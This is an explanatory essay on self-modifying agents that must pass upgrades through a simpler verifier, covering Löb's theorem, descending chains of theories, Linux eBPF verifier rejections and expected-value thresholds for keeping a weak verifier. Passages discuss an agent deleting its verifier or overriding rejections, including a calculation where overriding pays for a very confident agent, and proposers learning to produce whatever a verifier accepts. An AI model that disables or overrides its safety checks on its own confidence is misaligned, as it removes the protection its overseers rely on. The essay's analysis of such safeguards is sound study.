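# When a self-doubting agent values a weak verifier as protection against its own errors

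## An agent that checks its own upgrades before adopting them

A self-modifying agent is a program that pursues some goal and can rewrite its own code, including the code it reasons with. Rewriting can make the agent better at pursuing its goal, but a bad rewrite can be hard to undo because the damaged agent has to notice the damage itself. One safeguard is to split the agent into a proposer, which is capable but not fully trusted and comes up with upgrades, and a simpler verifier, which accepts or rejects each one. When the verifier rejects an upgrade, the agent takes a fallback, which usually means staying as it is.

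A verifier simple enough to trust will often reject upgrades that would have been fine. An agent that suspects its own reasoning contains errors it can't see still has some reason to keep the verifier, though an agent certain of its reasoning would see the rejections only as waste. Judging how strong that reason is takes logic and decision theory as much as engineering.

An agent cannot check its most important upgrades by predicting what its upgraded self would do and seeing whether it likes the result. If it could predict every action of a smarter successor, it would already be as smart as the successor. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this the Vingean principle. According to MIRI's *New report*, a self-improving agent must therefore reason about its successors in abstract terms. *Vingean reflection*, on the online reference work Arbital, gives the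 example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, and from that they concluded that it was competently trying to win. A self-modifying agent has to approve its successor on the same sort of evidence, a general argument about the design. If the argument is flawed, the agent may not find out until the successor is running.

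### The suggester-verifier architecture

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) formalized this division of labour as the suggester-verifier architecture, in which the "suggester" is the proposer. The agent makes one observation, o, and then picks one action, a. An action includes both what the agent does in the world and the internal state it leaves itself in, so rewriting its own code and leaving it unchanged both count as actions.

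The agent starts with a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation. It also has a definition of expected utility, EU(o, a), which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the agent expects things to go if it takes action a after observing o. The definition contains the agent's model of the world and is written in the language of set theory so that the proposer can prove things about it. The agent never has to calculate the value of EU(o, a).

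1. An observation o comes in.
2. The proposer, an "intelligent but not fully trusted component", looks for an improvement on the default action. It returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof.
3. The proof must end in one particular sentence, the target theorem: EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action). In words, a is at least as good as the default.
4. The verifier checks the proof, line by line, against the rules of a fixed formal theory T. This could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics.
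5. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is invalid, or the proposer returned an error, the agent takes the default action.

Step 4 does not depend on how clever the proposer is. Checking a proof is mechanical, however much ingenuity it took to find. The proposer could be a vast system that nobody understands, or a generator of random strings, and the verifier could still be a short program that a person can read in an afternoon.

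Fallenstein and Soares argue that the design is safe by considering two cases. If the agent takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the default. If it takes another action, T contains a proof that this action is at least as good. So the agent never does worse than its fallback policy. When the fallback is "do nothing", this guarantee is modest but useful. They connect it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's phrase about wanting an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The proposer is meant to make the agent beneficial, and the verifier is meant to keep it from being destructive.

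The second case assumes that the theorems of T are true, as Fallenstein and Soares state openly. Logicians call a theory sound when everything it proves is true, and the guarantee fails without soundness. The extreme failure is inconsistency, because every statement has a proof in an inconsistent theory. A proposer that stumbled on the contradiction could get any action past a verifier that was working exactly as designed. Even a single false theorem about the expected utility of a disastrous action would be enough to get that action approved. The guarantee also depends on how EU is defined. If the agent's model of the world leaves out something important, the verifier can approve a terrible action even when the proof is flawless.

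### What a theory cannot prove about itself

The agent can't get rid of the assumption by proving within T that T is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* opens with a rough version of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Such systems include ZFC and Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a theory that proves only truths does not prove a contradiction. A proof in T that T is sound would therefore give a proof in T that T is consistent, which the theorem rules out.

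The agent might need a certificate for only a single sentence A, such as "this action is at least as good as the default", rather than for everything T proves. It would then be enough for T to prove that if A is provable in T, then A is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only when it already proves A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls "the trivial case". T therefore can't give this assurance for the sentences it doesn't prove, which are the ones for which the agent would find it useful.

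Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", but does not prove A. Then adding "not A" to T as an axiom gives a consistent theory. This enlarged theory proves that A is not provable in T. But the enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly if T proves A, so it has proved its own consistency. No consistent theory of this kind can do that, so T must prove A.

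*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an agent M that acts only on proofs. M has an assistant that reasons in the same formal system and alerts M whenever it has proved a sentence that M could act on. The alert is useless to M, because only a line-by-line account of the actual proof would convince it, and that proof might be astronomically long even where a short argument shows that it exists. Dismissing the assistant doesn't help, because M has the same problem with its own reasoning: "M cannot even trust itself". According to the paper, both puzzles are easy to fix by changing the criteria under which M may act. Choosing a different formal system would not fix them, since no consistent system that includes PA can prove its own soundness.

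Gödel's result concerns only what a theory can prove about itself, and there are often other good grounds for thinking the theory consistent. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a principle of induction that PA itself cannot prove. An agent could likewise use a stronger theory to justify trusting a weaker one (one proposed remedy is a descending series of theories, each justifying trust in the next), but then the agent has nothing to justify trusting the strongest. These theorems rule out one route to complete certainty, but they give the agent no evidence that T is unsound and don't measure how worried it should be. A software bug or a bad model of the world is probably a greater risk to a real agent than a contradiction in ZFC.

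Fallenstein and Soares show that if an agent adopts its own soundness as an axiom, its theory becomes inconsistent. They also describe a version of the problem that uses almost no logic, called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants to press a button and does not care when. It can press now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found an argument that it will press it later still. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

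An agent that uses plain ZFC has no proof that its later self's proofs are reliable, so the verifier rejects the proposal to wait, and the agent takes its default action, which is to press the button. Here, this gap in ZFC protects the agent from an argument that is plausible but nonsensical. In other situations, the same gap stops the agent from approving rewrites that are obviously safe, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

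MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proof-based agents as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond such agents. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities in place of proofs runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives contradictions from several standard logics of knowledge and belief once the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of those logics. The paper also offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem, so it doesn't show that every reasoner must run into it.

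### Two kinds of error, and three ways to be weak

A verifier can err by rejecting a good upgrade (a false rejection) or accepting a bad one (a false acceptance). The bad upgrades that matter most here are unsound ones, which look good to the proposer but leave the agent reasoning wrongly or pursuing worse goals.

The verifier accepts a good upgrade with probability a and a bad one with probability b. A perfect verifier would have a = 1 and b = 0. The running example is a verifier with a = 0.3 and b = 0.001, which on average rejects 70 of every 100 good upgrades and accepts one of every 1,000 bad ones. In this example, a good upgrade adds 1% to the value at stake, and a bad one destroys all of it.

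Neither rate is very informative without the other. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses the same two rates and requires that the total risk over an endless series of upgrades stay finite while the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit. The second requirement rules out a verifier that rejects every upgrade, which would meet the first requirement but allow no improvements.

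Better engineering cannot always bring a up to 1 and b down to 0. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no verifier that always finishes with an answer can avoid both false acceptances and false rejections over all possible programs. In their proof, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. The proposed upgrade runs a copy of the verifier on the upgrade's own code, then outputs 0 if the verifier accepts it and 1 if the verifier rejects it. The verifier therefore either accepts an upgrade that scores no higher than the current agent or rejects one that does score higher. Nor can any randomized version of the verifier keep its chance of error at or below one third on every candidate.

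This upgrade is contrived, and few real upgrades will contain the verifier that checks them. But Moser and colleagues see it as a pure case of a problem they describe as routine in practice, where a proposer that can anticipate the verifier starts to produce whatever the verifier will accept.

If a designer can't prevent a verifier from both accepting bad upgrades and rejecting good ones, it is natural to guard harder against accepting bad ones, which does more harm, and to tolerate more rejections of good ones. This produces weak verifiers, which reject many good upgrades because their logic, search power or tests are limited, and each of these limits has different effects.

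A verifier with a weak logic can reject a good upgrade because its theory has no proof that the upgrade is good. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach zero. Mathematicians have proved this, but it cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic (PA). If the safety of an upgrade depended on a loop in its code finishing, and that loop followed a Goodstein sequence, a verifier restricted to PA might have to reject the upgrade forever.

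When search is limited, a proof may exist, but nobody finds it in time or it is too long for the verifier to read. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the proposer searches for the proof. The proof-based gates that Scrivens considers try to construct the proof themselves and reject the upgrade if they fail. Such a gate may look for only one simple kind of proof. Scrivens tested one that accepts a change to a model's parameters only if the change is small enough for a mathematical bound to guarantee safety. On GPT-2, a small language model, it accepted about 35% of the safe changes, close to the 30% in the running example. It accepted no unsafe changes, provided that the estimated constants in the bound were right.

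Crude tests are the most familiar case. The verifier runs the upgraded agent on a fixed set of tasks, or uses a reward model (a program trained to score outputs) to judge it. Moser and colleagues show that a verifier with a fixed limit on running time, facing a finite list of proposals, can avoid both kinds of mistake by trying everything out. But this holds only relative to a bounded score, which is a stand-in for what the agent cares about.

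As long as T is sound, weak logic and limited search can make the verifier reject good upgrades, but they can't make it accept upgrades that fail the standard. A weaker logic can even be safer, because it assumes less. ZFC can prove everything that PA can (after translation), so anyone who trusts ZFC has to trust PA, but not the reverse. Crude tests don't have this advantage, since a test that misses what matters can pass a bad upgrade as easily as it fails a good one.

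Suppose the agent can delete its verifier, which has just rejected an upgrade from the proposer. The agent has checked the argument for the upgrade and finds it convincing. A false rejection and a correct one can look exactly alike to the agent, because the upgrade seems good in both cases. If the agent takes its own conviction at face value, it will blame every such rejection on the verifier's weakness and want to delete it. But an agent that allows for a fault in its own reasoning has to suppose that some of the rejected upgrades would have added their 1% and that others would have destroyed everything. Whether it would choose to keep the verifier, by its own present goals and beliefs, depends on how many of each it expects.

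## Why a weak verifier rejects good upgrades

An agent that can't tell whether a particular rejection was a mistake may still know a good deal about its verifier's weaknesses. Some of the losses they cause can be remedied without loosening the standard for acceptance. So an agent deciding whether to keep its verifier should ask why the verifier rejects good upgrades, as well as how often.

### Successors that reason in the same theory

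Some upgrades that change very little are among the hardest to certify. Suppose the agent's verifier uses a theory T, and the proposer suggests a successor with a faster proof search, a fallback at least as good, and a verifier that uses a theory T′. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to approve this successor by the same argument that justified its own design, namely that it never does worse than its fallback. The argument works in T if T can prove that T′ is reliable on this point.

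Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory T from proving its own reliability. The simplest way around this is a descending chain of theories. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 is ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever ZFC proves is true, T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that starts with T7 can prove that T6 is reliable, so its verifier approves a successor that uses T6. That successor can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the agent uses plain ZFC, the last theory in the chain. An eighth rewrite might be just as good as the first seven, but the same argument can't justify it, so the verifier rejects it.

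A designer could start at T1000 and get a thousand rewrites, but would have to assume more at the outset. Fallenstein and Soares note that every theory in the chain is consistent if one grants ZFC and a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a related principle of self-trust into the proof-checking program HOL4, and that principle also depends on a large-cardinal assumption. Each successor in the chain also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, so its verifier may reject upgrades that the parent's verifier would have passed.

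### A sequence that does not run out

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, found a way to keep going forever. Here the numbering runs upwards. Each theory Tn consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) plus a single axiom:

*If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tn+1 is consistent.*

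If ZFC is consistent, then for each n, Tn can prove by a mechanical check that n does not encode a proof of ZFC's inconsistency. It can therefore prove that Tn+1 is consistent.

Fallenstein argues that a chain of trust with no bottom is safe, although it looks suspicious. The argument first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The condition in Tn's axiom is false, so the axiom adds nothing and Tn is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is equivalent to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to T0. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T0 is consistent, or equivalently, that if T0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

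Suppose T0 were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this, because the derivation of the contradiction can be checked line by line. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So T0 is consistent as long as ZFC is. The later theories are too, because if one were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove both that its successor is consistent and that it isn't.

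Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound. But consistency is enough for Π1 statements, which have the form "for every number l, P(l) holds", where a computer can check each case. If such a statement is false, it has a counterexample that PA can verify, so any of these theories that proved the statement would contradict itself. "For every time l, the AI has not destroyed the world by time l" is a Π1 statement, provided that the world is computable. "The button gets pressed eventually" is not, because no finite check could refute it.

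This suits a verifier whose main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. It is less useful for upgrades whose only benefit is that they achieve something. Fallenstein and Soares show how to verify many of these upgrades for an agent that discounts the future, so that later utility counts for less and the total is finite. The agent takes the new action's discounted utility up to some time t, adds the most it could still gain afterwards, and compares the sum with the default's discounted utility up to some time t′. If the sum is at least as large for every choice of t and t′, the new action is at least as good overall. When the utilities and discount factors are computable rational numbers, each comparison is a finite calculation, so the whole claim is a Π1 statement. This method doesn't help the agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when, because that agent doesn't discount the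 future.

The restriction can be relaxed only so far. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports that endless sequences also exist for a somewhat stronger kind of trust, which covers statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that...". One level further up, no program can list such a sequence, and an agent presumably has to compute which theory its successor will use. Even at the bottom level, the agent can certify each handover when it comes to it, but PA can't prove in advance that every theory in a computable sequence proves the next one trustworthy.

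The agent doesn't lose all its mathematical strength along the sequence either. Fallenstein shows that, by a standard measure of strength, the theories stop getting weaker after some finite number of steps. But the workshop report *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* observes that such an agent has to modify itself at every step, because it can trust a successor but not an exact copy of itself. An agent of this general type also can't trust its own notes. If it proves a difficult theorem, writes the result in a notebook and comes back to it a week later, it can work out that it must have proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true.

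A verifier could also stop requiring proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and it sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximizers keep their properties over time. Dropping the proof requirement removes one cause of false rejections. But a verifier that accepts upgrades because they are probably good will sometimes accept a bad one, even when its theory is sound and its code has no bugs.

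### The Gödel machine cannot rule out a lucky contradiction

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that rewriting now leads to higher utility than leaving its code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later. Schmidhuber counts this as a strength, because any rewrite that passes must be better than all the rewrites the machine could have had by waiting.

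It also makes the proof very hard to get, as Fallenstein and Soares point out. If the machine waits, it remains a Gödel machine, and it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later find a "proof" in favour of any policy at all, and could happen to pick the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than waiting.

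This is an absurd reason to wait, because a machine that accepts arbitrary policies is far more likely to pick a terrible one than the best one. But a proof that one action beats another has to cover every case the theory leaves open, however far-fetched, unless the theory also provides a way to quantify how unlikely that case is.

Schmidhuber is not much worried by limits on what the machine can prove, because if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly here. A person can have good outside reasons to believe that ZFC is consistent, and can conclude that a rewrite is an improvement. The machine can't use those reasons unless somebody adds them as axioms. A better remedy is probably to compare each proposal with a simple fixed fallback, such as doing nothing, whose results don't depend on the machine's theory. The agent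 then gives up Schmidhuber's guarantee, and may settle for a small improvement on doing nothing when more searching would have found a large one.

### Proofs that nobody finds in time

A theory strong enough to prove that an upgrade is good doesn't help if the search fails to find the proof within its limits of time and memory, as Schmidhuber notes of the Gödel machine. If the verifier searches for proofs itself, a designer can reduce the number of good upgrades lost this way by having the proposer search instead, as Fallenstein and Soares do.

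The best measurements of this come from Linux, where the proposers are mostly human programmers. The kernel, the core of the operating system, lets users load small programs that run inside it through a system called eBPF. A bug in one of these programs could crash the whole machine, so a verifier in the kernel examines every program first and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, collected 72 code changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get past the verifier. In all 72 cases the original program was safe. They searched specifically for problems with the verifier, so these cases don't measure how often it is wrong, but they do show what causes the problems. In the largest group, 27 cases, programmers had to split up or simplify a program that was too complex for the verifier to finish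 checking. Another 22 changes got the compiler to produce code that the verifier could analyze.

Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed letting the user's side supply the missing reasoning. When the verifier gets stuck, it works out what fact would let it continue and sends that fact out of the kernel, where a large automated solver looks for a proof. The kernel checks the proof it gets back, and if the proof holds, the verifier continues from where it stopped.

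Sun's example shows how small the missing step can be. A program shifts an arbitrary 32-bit number so that only its sign remains, leaving either 0 or −1. It then takes the bitwise AND of the result and −134, which gives either 0 or −134. One branch runs only if this value equals −136, which is impossible, so a mistake on that branch is harmless. The verifier tracks ranges and individual bits but loses the fact that only two values are possible, so it treats the mistake as reachable and rejects the program. The solver proves in 715 steps that the branch is unreachable, and the kernel only has to check those steps.

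With proofs supplied in this way, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. Sun explained on the kernel mailing list that the 512 were left from 1,588 program files after removing those that put the verifier through the same analysis as another file. The largest proofs were about 8 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in around three seconds. If a self-modifying agent could also recover 79% of the false rejections in the running example, the acceptance rate for good upgrades would rise from 30% to about 85%, and b would stay at 0.001 as long as the new checking code was correct. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentage for upgrades to an agent, but the result shows that a verifier can be weak mainly because it isn't given proofs.

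The condition about the checking code matters because a bug in that code could let a bad program through. Sun's changes keep the same standard of safety, but they add a proof checker of about 5,000 lines to the kernel and also alter the existing verifier. Sun argues that the checker is far simpler than the alternative, which is to trust a solver of more than 500,000 lines in the kernel. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, had argued for going further. Under their proposal, the kernel would hold a definition of safety and a proof checker that never change, and each application could find proofs however it liked. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their code to guide the proof, which a lightweight checker then examines.

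The opposite approach is to improve the verifier itself. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) adds a quick check that recognizes some branches as unreachable. The unmodified verifier wrongly rejected five safe test programs with code on such branches, and the modified one accepted all five. On 5,563 existing test configurations, including 1,514 programs that it ought to reject, it gave the same verdicts as before. This takes less work than producing a proof for every program, and the tests are good evidence that nothing broke. An agent that doubts its own reasoning is in a worse position to make such a change, because it would be using that reasoning to edit its own safeguard. If the agent instead supplies proofs for the verifier to check, no one has to trust the reasoning that produced them.

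Jia and colleagues propose dropping the kernel's verifier entirely. In their system, Rex, programmers write in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler rules out many errors, and further checks run during execution. This avoids many needless rejections, but the compiler and its tools must then be trusted too. An agent tempted to delete its verifier would likewise have to examine what it would be trusting instead.

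### When the proposer outgrows the criteria

Better proofs don't help if the verifier requires a proof of the wrong thing. The designers of a frozen verifier wrote its criteria with certain kinds of upgrade in mind. As the proposer improves, it may come up with designs whose advantages those criteria can't express, perhaps because they depend on a better model of the world than the one built into the verifier's definition of expected utility. Linux has a mild form of this problem. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype in which the kernel only checks certificates and never searches for missing facts. It works for a subset of eBPF programs so far. A central design problem is that the safety policy shared by the kernel and the certificate producer has to evolve as the kernel gains new features, so even a very simple checker may need new rules.

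In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the computer scientist Nada Amin (2026) describes a scheme for changing the rules without simply switching off the check. It distinguishes a substrate, which is the system that changes, a gate, which is the verifier, and a proposer, which has to supply whatever evidence the gate requires. The main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level of the tower runs the one below it, and a program can propose changes to its own rules, which are held at the level above.

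In the example, the policy is that a change may give meaning to expressions that had none, but must not alter the results of expressions that already worked. One proposal lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate admits this proposal because it comes with a proof that the policy holds. Another proposal would double every numerical result. It would alter results that were already right, so no valid proof exists and the gate refuses it.

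The gate's policy can change, but only through the gate one level up, whose own policy can change only through the next gate, and so on. In *lean-grey*, Amin's version of the tower in the proof language Lean, the levels have no end, and the program creates them as it needs them. But the tower can't modify the independent proof checker that inspects the evidence.

The companion program *climber* shows fairly clearly how much this adds to plain freezing in the case of logic. It begins with a small theory, T0, and lets a language model propose new axioms, each with a proof in Lean that the axiom is sound. One extension, T1, proves that T0 is consistent, and the project includes a proof that T0 couldn't have done this itself. So the theory gets stronger, whereas the agent in the descending chain could only get weaker. But the extra strength comes from Lean, which was there from the start and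 doesn't change. A frozen verifier that accepted Lean proofs directly could have certified the same conclusions. The tower adds the freedom to state criteria in new terms and to build on extensions already admitted, but it doesn't change the outermost logical limit.

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) argues more generally that a system has to hold some criterion fixed while it judges a change, though it can later revise that criterion under another one. On this view, the tower replaces a permanent freeze with a series of temporary ones. That should reduce false rejections in the long run, but it also makes some mistakes more harmful. Wrongly accepting an ordinary upgrade leaves the agent with one bad upgrade, but if a higher gate wrongly accepts a looser policy, every later proposal at the level below is held to a lower standard. It would therefore make sense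 for higher gates to be stricter.

*Nidus* (2026), a system for AI-assisted engineering, doesn't use the levels. Its rules are in the same file as the work they govern, and a proposed change to the rules goes through the same automatic check as any other change. This is risky because relaxing the rules once could make it easier to relax them again. As a partial defence, a designer can mark some rules as immutable, and the program that applies the rules stays outside the file.

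### Delayed upgrades and lost ones

A rejection often only delays an upgrade, although we have so far counted the whole upgrade as lost. In the 72 Linux cases, the developers found workarounds and their programs eventually ran. If an upgrade would provide a 1% gain spread evenly over the rest of the agent's life, and repairing it takes a tenth of that time, the agent loses a tenth of the gain, or 0.1%.

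Repairs can be slow for reasons that have little to do with the upgrade. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), the verifier's error message identifies the instruction where checking stopped. The program lost its proof of safety at an earlier instruction, which the developer has to find by hand in a long log. A verifier that reported the missing fact, as Sun's does, would shorten the delay without accepting anything it shouldn't.

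Some losses are permanent. Searching longer won't find a proof that the theory doesn't contain, and the agent can't reach the eighth rewrite in the descending chain unless someone supplies a new argument or a stronger theory. An upgrade that the criteria can't describe has to wait for new criteria, which a frozen verifier never gets. In a middle case, the verifier accepts a reduced version of the upgrade. BMC, an eBPF program that speeds up the caching system Memcached, needed only two parts in principle. Jia and colleagues recount that its developers had to split it into seven to satisfy the verifier and also limit the size of the data it could handle. The split took extra effort and reduced performance somewhat, while the data limit remained a loss for as long as the verifier's own limit stood.

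When a search fails, the agent usually can't tell whether the proof is hard to find or doesn't exist. For theories like PA and ZFC, no procedure can settle that question for every statement. So the proposer will tend to revise the upgrade and try again, which makes both good and bad upgrades more likely to be accepted eventually. In the running example, suppose the proposer submits ten versions of each upgrade and, unrealistically, that the verifier's verdicts on them are independent. The chance that a good upgrade gets through then rises from 30% to about 97%, and the chance that a bad one does rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

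## The expected value of checking a single upgrade

Allowing ten attempts per upgrade would make the running example's verifier accept more good upgrades and more bad ones. To tell whether that change is worthwhile, the agent needs to know the acceptance rates, how likely a proposal is to be good, and how the gain from a good upgrade compares with the loss from a bad one.

Let p be the chance that a proposal is good, by the agent's own estimate. Finding a sensible value for p is a hard problem in itself, so for now suppose the agent has one. A good upgrade gains g and a bad one loses L, both relative to the fallback of staying as it is. The agent can follow one of three policies:

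- Adopt every proposal, which is worth pg − (1−p)L on average.
- Adopt only what the verifier accepts, which is worth pag − (1−p)bL.
- Never upgrade, which is worth 0.

Using the verifier beats never upgrading when the gains it lets through exceed the losses it lets through, so pag > (1−p)bL. It beats adopting everything when the losses it prevents exceed the gains it forfeits, so (1−p)(1−b)L > p(1−a)g. Rearranging both conditions shows that the verifier is the best of the three exactly when

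(L/g)(b/a) < p/(1−p) < (L/g)(1−b)/(1−a).

The middle term is the odds that a proposal is good. If p is 0.75, for instance, the odds are 3 to 1.

Some value of p fits between the two bounds whenever a is larger than b. So a verifier can be wrong most of the time and still be the best choice for some agent, as long as it accepts good upgrades more often than bad ones. If a equals b, the verdict is unrelated to quality and the range disappears. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, found something close to this on a commercial platform that improves its own AI agents. A language model there scored sets of training data and was supposed to mark down sets dominated by a few tasks. In the deployed configuration, it returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however lopsided the data were. Nobody had noticed, because it always returned a score and never reported an error.

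A perfect verifier would be the best choice at every p strictly between 0 and 1, but Moser and colleagues proved that none can exist in the general case, even when the proposer can't see the verifier.

### The running example

In the running example, L/g is 100 and b/a is 1/300, so the lower bound is odds of 1 to 3, or p = 0.25. The upper bound is odds of 100 × 0.999/0.7, about 143 to 1, or p ≈ 0.993. The table gives the average result of one proposal as a percentage of the value at stake. A policy of never upgrading is always worth 0.

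| Chance p that the proposal is good | Adopt everything | Use the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −89.9 | −0.06 |
| 0.25 | −74.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −49.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | −9.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.296 |
| 0.993 | 0.293 | 0.297 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.300 |

At p = 0.99, an agent that adopts every upgrade has an expected gain of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, for a net of −0.01. With the verifier, its expected gain falls to 0.297, but its expected loss falls to 0.001. At p = 0.999, the agent nets about 0.30 with the verifier and 0.90 without it.

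Without a verifier, adopting everything beats doing nothing only when p exceeds 100/101, or about 0.9901. So for almost the whole range in which the verifier is the best choice, the agent's next best choice is never to upgrade. The verifier restrains an agent that would otherwise adopt everything only when p is between 0.9901 and 0.9930. Its advantage over the next best policy peaks at about 0.296 at the bottom of that range and falls to zero at the top. An agent that revises its estimate of p from 99.0% to 99.3% therefore goes from valuing the verifier most to having no use for it, and it is hard to imagine an agent measuring its own reliability that finely.

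Different improvements to the verifier move the two ends of the range. Halving b lowers the bottom from 0.25 to about 0.14 and leaves the top almost unchanged. To make the verifier worth keeping for a confident agent, a designer has to reduce false rejections. If proofs supplied by the proposer raised a to 85%, as in the calculation based on Sun's Linux results, the top would rise from 0.993 to about 0.9985.

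Ten independent attempts bring a to about 97% and b to about 1%, which gives a range for p of 0.51 to 0.9997. At p = 0.99, where the agent's proposals are nearly always sound, resubmitting them more than triples the value of the verifier, from 0.296 to 0.95. At p = 0.5, where half the proposals are sound, resubmitting turns a gain of 0.10 into a small loss.

Doctors have used the same three-way comparison for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. The derivation also includes the risks of the test, which the calculation above leaves out. If each check reduced the agent's payoff by 0.1, a tenth of what a good upgrade brings, the range where checking is worthwhile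 would shrink to between 0.5 and 0.992. This reduction mostly hurts the doubtful agent, which has less to gain from each proposal.

### What the agent learns from a verdict

By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an upgrade is good by a/b, which is 300 here. A rejection multiplies them by (1−a)/(1−b), which is about 0.7. An agent that gives an upgrade even odds should be 99.7% confident in it after an acceptance, but its confidence should fall only to 41% after a rejection.

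At p = 0.99, the odds that the upgrade is good start at 99 to 1. An acceptance raises them to 29,700 to 1. A rejection lowers them to about 69 to 1, which still leaves a 98.6% chance that the upgrade is good. The agent should nevertheless obey the rejection, because a bad upgrade loses 100 times as much as a good one gains. It therefore needs odds better than 100 to 1 to adopt an upgrade, and overriding the verifier would lose 0.44 on average.

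The agent can turn down a rejected upgrade without believing the verdict, because the odds were already slightly too low to justify adopting it at 99 to 1, before the verifier ran. The rejection is at most very weak evidence of a fault in the upgrade. It mainly leaves the agent without the strong evidence that an acceptance would have provided. Since the verifier rejects 70% of good upgrades, an agent that took each rejection as proof that its reasoning had failed would soon trust itself far too little.

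After a rejection, an agent with p = 0.999 still has odds of about 700 to 1 in favor of the upgrade, and overriding would gain 0.86 on average. If the agent would override every rejection, consulting the verifier can't change what it does.

### Why a less accurate judge can deserve a veto

If 1,000 separate agents each have one proposal that they find convincing, and 990 of the proposals are good, the agents are right 99% of the time. The verifier accepts about 297 of the good proposals and almost certainly rejects all ten bad ones, so it is right about 31% of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, the verifier seems far too unreliable to overrule the agents.

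If all the agents go ahead, they gain 990 in total and lose 1,000. If they obey the verifier, they gain about 297 and lose about 1 on average, because there is roughly a 1% chance that one of the ten bad upgrades gets through. The verifier makes far more mistakes than the agents, but nearly all of them give up a gain of only 1, while each of the agents' mistakes causes a loss of 100.

If a bad upgrade lost only as much value as a good one gains, the agents would gain 980 by trusting themselves and 297 by obeying the verifier. With equal stakes, giving this verifier a veto helps only when p is below about 0.59. For an agent with p = 0.99, the veto helps only if a bad upgrade loses at least 69 times what a good one gains. If it loses more than 29,700 times as much, even the upgrades the verifier accepts are too risky, and the agent should stop upgrading.

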